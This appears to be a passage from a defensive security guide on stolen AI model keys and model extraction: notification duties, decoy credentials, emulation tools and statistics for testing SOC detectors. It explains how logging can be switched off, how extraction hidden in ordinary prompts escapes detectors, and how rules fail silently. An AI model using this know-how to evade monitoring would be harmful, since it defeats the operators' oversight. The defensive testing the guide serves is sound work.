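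Lineage tests don't need marks. DuFFin, the lineage test in the benchmark, measured how often each model's answers to 508 multiple-choice questions matched the original's. The three copies matched the original on 25%, 25% and 47% of questions, while four models not extracted from it matched on 28%, 36%, 55% and 70%. When each copy is paired with each of those four models, the copy scores higher in only 2 of the 12 pairs (17%), whereas guessing would give 50%.

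The comparison was a somewhat unfair test of DuFFin, because three of the four other models belong to the same Qwen family as the original and might well give similar answers. But only one of the three copies scored higher than even the fourth model, which was made by Mistral.

Logs are therefore better evidence than tests on the finished model. They can show which prompts each account sent and which answers it received, but not what anyone did with those answers.

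### Whom to notify and what they will ask for

The company should tell the provider about a stolen key on the first day. Other notifications depend on what was lost, what data was involved and what the contracts require.

| Whom to notify | When | What they are likely to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider or cloud platform | At once | Account number, key identifier, times, Regions, models, request IDs, source addresses, proof that the key no longer works |
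| Company that sold the cyber-insurance policy | As soon as the policy requires, often before hiring outside investigators | Date of discovery, invoices, several months of normal spending, cost of the response, steps taken to limit the loss |
| Police | Once the key is dead and the logs are safe | A timeline, the amount lost, original logs, a contact person |
| Data protection authority | Under EU law, within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | Whose data, what kind, likely consequences, what the company has done |

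The key identifier is safe to share, but no report should include the secret part of the key. All times should be in one time zone, preferably UTC, because the provider's logs usually use it.

AHA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a hospital association's notice about a different threat, lists the usual places to report an incident in the United States: the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, a local FBI field office and CISA's 24-hour operations centre. The FBI asks for the date, time and location of the incident, the type of activity, the number of people affected, the type of equipment used, the organisation's name and a contact. For a stolen model key, "location" could cover the thief's network addresses and the cloud Regions involved, and "equipment" could cover the client software shown in the logs.

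Investigators and insurers may ask how the company knows that nobody has changed the logs. The SOC can calculate a hash of each exported file, record who exported it and when, and work only on copies. If the original's hash still matches later, the file has not changed since the hash was calculated.

Without the text of the prompts, the insurer may have to assume that the theft involved personal data and notify the data protection authority.

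A provider that reports extraction should ask its lawyers before handing over prompts, because the prompts may contain the personal data of people who had nothing to do with the campaign. The account records, request times and a few sample prompts may be enough for a first report, and the police can request the rest through a court.

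## Testing whether the monitoring works

Responding to a stolen key depends on receiving an alert, having complete logs and knowing whose key it is. A SOC can check all three by simulating the abuses harmlessly. The five tests below start with basic logging, because the later results mean little if logging fails.

### Find a known call

An engineer sends a model one prompt containing a random word and notes the time. An analyst then has 15 minutes to find the call in the SIEM by searching the invocation log for the word and the audit log for the time and key. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average log delivery time of about 5 minutes but does not guarantee it. Tracebit, which sells decoy credentials, found that this delivery time makes up most of its detection delay.

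The analyst should check that the source address, key identifier, model and token counts have arrived too. The engineer then repeats the call by every route a thief could take, including Regions the company doesn't use, the bedrock-mantle endpoint and a direct call that bypasses the gateway. On Google's Vertex AI, the engineer should first turn on Data Access logging, since the developer Minosity-VR (2026) reported in *New attack technique* that model calls left no audit record without it.

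### Switch logging off

In a test account that feeds the same SIEM, an engineer deletes the Bedrock invocation logging settings without telling the analysts on duty. On other days the engineer redirects the log to different storage or stops the CloudTrail trail. The SOC passes if someone phones the engineer before a deadline. The deadline has to allow enough time for the rules in use to raise an alert. Splunk's deletion rule can take 70 minutes on its default schedule, so the SOC could fail a one-hour test even when the rule works correctly.

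AWS's *Managing data consistency in CloudTrail* warns that stopping or starting a trail does not take effect everywhere at once. A call made seconds after the engineer stops the trail may therefore still appear. The engineer should wait, confirm that a known call is missing, restore logging and confirm that another call arrives.

Logs can also stop because a permission expires or a disk fills up, and rules that detect changed settings won't catch these failures. A script that makes a known call every hour covers these cases if the SIEM raises an alert whenever the log record of that call fails to arrive.

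### Plant a decoy key

No program needs a decoy key, so any use of it is suspicious. The free service Canarytokens generates AWS keys in the usual file format and alerts the owner when someone uses one. Alerts arrive 2 to 30 minutes after the key is used, because they depend on Amazon's logs (Canarytokens, *AWS API Keys Canarytoken*).

A company can also make its own decoy credentials by attaching a policy that denies every action. In hrbrmstr's experiment, such a policy blocked every attempted model call but still allowed `GetCallerIdentity`, so the decoys looked genuine to anyone who checked them. The thieves searched for .env files, AWS credentials files and the settings of AI coding tools such as Cursor and Aider, so these are good places to put decoys. Using a different decoy on each machine will reveal which one leaked.

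Most companies can create enough keys to do this. According to Tracebit's *Deploying effective canary AWS credentials*, one AWS account can hold up to 10,000 active long-term keys. The number of temporary credentials is practically unlimited, but they expire, so the company has to keep replacing them.

The SOC should first use each decoy itself, from outside the company network, and time the alert. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* describes a real intrusion in which the attacker tested a decoy AWS key. This was the main signal that led staff to contain the attack within minutes.

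An untouched decoy is weak evidence that there has been no theft, since thieves can recognise some decoys issued by shared public services, as Trevor points out in *There's an AWS feature nobody uses for detection. I fixed that*. CloudTrail may also miss some uses of a key. Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) describes a second check using AWS's credential report, which lists when each key was last used and for which service. AWS produces the report at most once every four hours, and the report doesn't include the caller's address or the exact action.

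### Start an unapproved local model

The tester takes an ordinary claims department laptop, installs Ollama, downloads a small model and asks it about an invented customer. The SOC should receive an alert about the program or the model file. In a harder version, the tester copies llama.cpp's server from a USB stick under another name, along with a model file that has a false extension. There is then no download or familiar program name to detect, so the SOC has to rely on the file's first four bytes or on GPU activity.

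On a shared GPU server, the tester can run a model on one GPU for two hours without scheduling a job. The next day's reconciliation should show two extra unexplained GPU-hours. If the unexplained total normally varies by ten GPU-hours a day for innocent reasons, nobody will notice the extra two. The SOC then needs to clear up those innocent discrepancies first.

### Replay an extraction-like query set

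A company that sells access to its model or runs a public chatbot can test its monitoring by sending the model public questions and discarding the answers. At one cent per call, a window of 1,500 queries costs $15. Liu and colleagues have released their code, and a tester can assemble similar queries from the public sources they used.

Most of this test can run offline. The tester replaces 5%, 10% or 25% of the queries in windows of past traffic with test queries, then runs the detector on the result. In one of Liu and colleagues' timing tests, 300 windows took under seven minutes. One live replay through several test accounts then shows whether the logging, account linking and alerts work together.

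The query set should include some ordinary chat prompts as well as obvious templates. Published detectors often miss extraction that uses ordinary prompts, so the tester should record any miss as a gap, though it may not be a fault that needs fixing. If another company supplies the model, the tester needs that company's permission to replay the queries, because its detectors may flag them. Afterwards, the SOC should remove the test queries from its reference traffic and baselines.

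### Published emulation tools

Emulation tools carry out known attack steps in the user's own account, so the SOC doesn't have to script them. The Bedrock test in Stratus Red Team (2024), Datadog's open-source tool, requests access to a Claude model and calls it. Stratus Red Team's *Invoke a Vertex AI Model* describes a similar test for Google Cloud. Minosity-VR proposed that test in spring 2026, so a tester should check that the installed version includes it. Vectra AI's *Stop CloudTrail Trail* covers a logging test in another tool, DeRF. Mitigant's *AI Red Teaming* advertises a commercial set of attacks on Bedrock. Splunk's *Aws Bedrock Claude* provides artificial invocation logs that a SOC can load into its SIEM.

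| Tool | What it exercises | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Stratus Red Team, Bedrock | Checking a model's availability, submitting a use case, accepting the agreement, calling the model | Listing all models; heavy use |
| Stratus Red Team, Vertex AI | One request to a Gemini model for a joke about cloud security | Heavy use; several Regions |
| Stratus Red Team, Google Cloud logging | Disabling Data Access logs; deleting or disabling the export of logs | Model calls |
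| Vectra AI's DeRF, logging | Stopping a CloudTrail trail and restarting it | Model calls |
| Mitigant | Bedrock's access control, logging and document stores | Other clouds, for now |
| Splunk's sample logs | Rules for hostile prompts and for calls across Regions | Whether real logs reach the SIEM |

Before running a tool, the SOC should write down which rules it expects to fire. The Bedrock test in Stratus should trigger a first-use rule in an account that has never called that model. It should not trigger Elastic's list-then-call rule, because it looks up one model instead of listing them all. If the tester runs it with an identity that lacks permission, it should trigger Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Unauthorized Foundation Model Access Attempt* rule, which detects denied requests for model access.

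The October 2024 version calls Claude 3 Sonnet by default. If the account can no longer use that model, the test may end without a successful call, and the analyst could wrongly blame the logs. The tester can choose another model by setting `STRATUS_RED_TEAM_BEDROCK_MODEL`.

Testing a volume rule takes many calls. The rule in Elastic's *AWS Bedrock High-Frequency Single-Model Inference API Probing* needs 500 successful calls to one model by one identity. The tester can exceed that with 600 calls of ten input tokens and four output tokens each, which costs about five cents at the illustrative prices given earlier.

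For a full exercise, the SOC could follow a scenario that AWS has published, in which an attacker exploits a web application, takes the server's credentials and calls Bedrock in several Regions. Two more steps would make it more realistic. The first is to start by calling `GetCostAndUsage`, which returns the account's spending, as one attacker did in the experiment that Cabra describes. The second is to request a higher quota, as attackers sometimes do. AWS records this request as `RequestServiceQuotaIncrease` under the Service Quotas service, so a search of Bedrock events alone would miss it.

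### Five measures

The results are easier to compare over time as numbers. These are illustrative figures for the insurer:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of model calls logged | 19,400 calls in the SIEM ÷ 20,000 in the provider's usage figures | 97% |
| Delay from call to alert | Ten tests with a stolen key | Median 10 minutes, longest 41 |
| Detection rate by scenario | Tests detected ÷ tests run | Stolen key 10 of 10, local model 6 of 10, diluted extraction 2 of 10 |
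| False alerts per analyst per day | 24 false alerts ÷ 4 analysts | 6 |
| Share of keys with a named owner | 430 ÷ 500 | 86% |

The total number of calls must come from a source other than the log under test, or the calculated share logged will always be 100%. Even at 97%, the gap could be serious if all 600 missing calls came from one Region. The SOC should not average the detection rates either, because the overall rate here, 60%, does not show the weakness on diluted extraction.

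At the Jet Night thief's rate of about $2,080 a minute, the median delay would cost about $21,000 and the longest about $85,000. The insurer's median alert would also have come too late to stop the intruder in Brucato and Clark's study from gaining administrator rights, which took eight minutes.

Six false alerts at 15 minutes each take an hour and a half of an analyst's day. The SOC would have nobody to phone about 70 of the keys. It should also call a random sample of the listed owners, because some may have left the company or may not recognise the key.

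### How many harmless windows to test

A detector that raises no false alarms in a short test may still raise many in daily use. If its true false positive rate is p, the chance of no false alarm in n independent harmless windows is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Windows without a false alarm | Highest compatible rate |
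|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one false alarm occurs, supporting a rate of 0.3% takes about 1,600 windows instead of 1,000.

The windows must also be independent. Liu and colleagues' rate of 0.3% comes from 2,100 harmless windows, but in each run they drew all 50 windows for a pair from the same fifth of that pair's harmless queries. If that fifth contained 3,000 queries, two random windows of 1,500 would share 750 on average. Because of this overlap, the 2,100 windows provide less evidence than 2,100 separate batches of real traffic would.

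Suppose the insurer's chatbot receives 5,000 questions a day, enough for about 3.3 windows. Collecting 1,000 windows would take 300 days, but collecting 50 would take only 15. At that volume, a false positive rate of 5.8% would cause one false alarm about every five days, which is probably acceptable. A provider that checks 10,000 windows a day would get 580 false alarms a day at the same rate, so it needs the 1,000-window test. It could collect that many windows in a few hours, but many would come from the same customers doing the same work, so it should spread the collection over several weeks and many customers.

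A few successful detection tests can't establish a high detection rate. At 95% confidence, ten detections in ten independent tests are compatible with a true rate as low as 74%, and supporting a rate of at least 95% takes 59 tests without a miss. Real thieves vary their methods, so repeating one script 59 times mainly shows that the logs and alerts work reliably for that script.

### Failures that look like success

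METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had a usage dashboard when an attacker stole one of its model keys in March 2026, but the attacker used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks before anyone recognised the theft (METR, 2026). METR's staff were used to large evaluations and spurious error messages, so the heavy use did not look strange. Not all dashboard users could see the requests that had hit rate limits. The model's developer had provided the credits free, so there was no bill to notice, and METR could not set a spending limit on the key. METR has since added spending alerts where possible and worked to remove unhelpful alerts. A SOC with similar workloads should test its monitoring during its busiest week as well as a quiet one.

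A renamed log field can stop a rule from matching without causing an error. The rule in Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Claude Hostile Prompt Sentiment* reads prompts from `input.inputBodyJson.messages{}.content{}.text` and drops any record where that field is empty. If a new model or software update moves the prompt to another field, the rule finds nothing, just as it would if there were no hostile prompts. Changed values can have the same effect, as when CloudTrail stopped recording Bedrock's error codes in 2024. The SOC can keep a sample event for each rule, replay it regularly and track how often the important fields are empty. It also needs to make new test calls with known content, because an old sample will keep passing after the live format changes.

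A rule may also search too short a period. Elastic's rule for denied access requests runs every five minutes and searches the last six. If a SIEM selects records by the time of the call, a record that takes five minutes to arrive has a 20% chance of being included in a search, and one that takes more than six minutes is always missed. Searching by arrival time avoids this.

Sometimes the test itself is wrong. Vectra AI's page lists the event for stopping a trail as "StopTrail", but Datadog Security Labs' code for the same attack uses the AWS command `StopLogging`. An analyst who searches for the wrong name will find no events, even if logging works. Exempting the test account from alerts also invalidates the results.

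A detector can pass a test even if its baseline was learned during an intrusion. Suppose a key normally produces 40,000 output tokens an hour, but a thief was adding 60,000 while the SOC built the baseline. The median is then 100,000. If a tester adds another 60,000 and hourly variation is unchanged, the cumulative detector still raises an alert in the second hour. It still doesn't detect the original thief, so the test can't replace the first review of each key's usage.

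### When to test again

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model | Known call, checking the prompt and token fields; query replay; baseline review |
| New provider | All five tests |
| Changed log format | Known call; sample events for every rule |
| New Region or gateway | Known call; logging switched off |
| Update to EDR software | Unapproved local model; access to key files |

Providers may change a log format without warning, so some tests should run automatically. Datadog Security Labs suggests running Stratus in a nightly software build. The SOC could combine this with the hourly known call and run the full set of tests every three months, with different analysts on duty each time.
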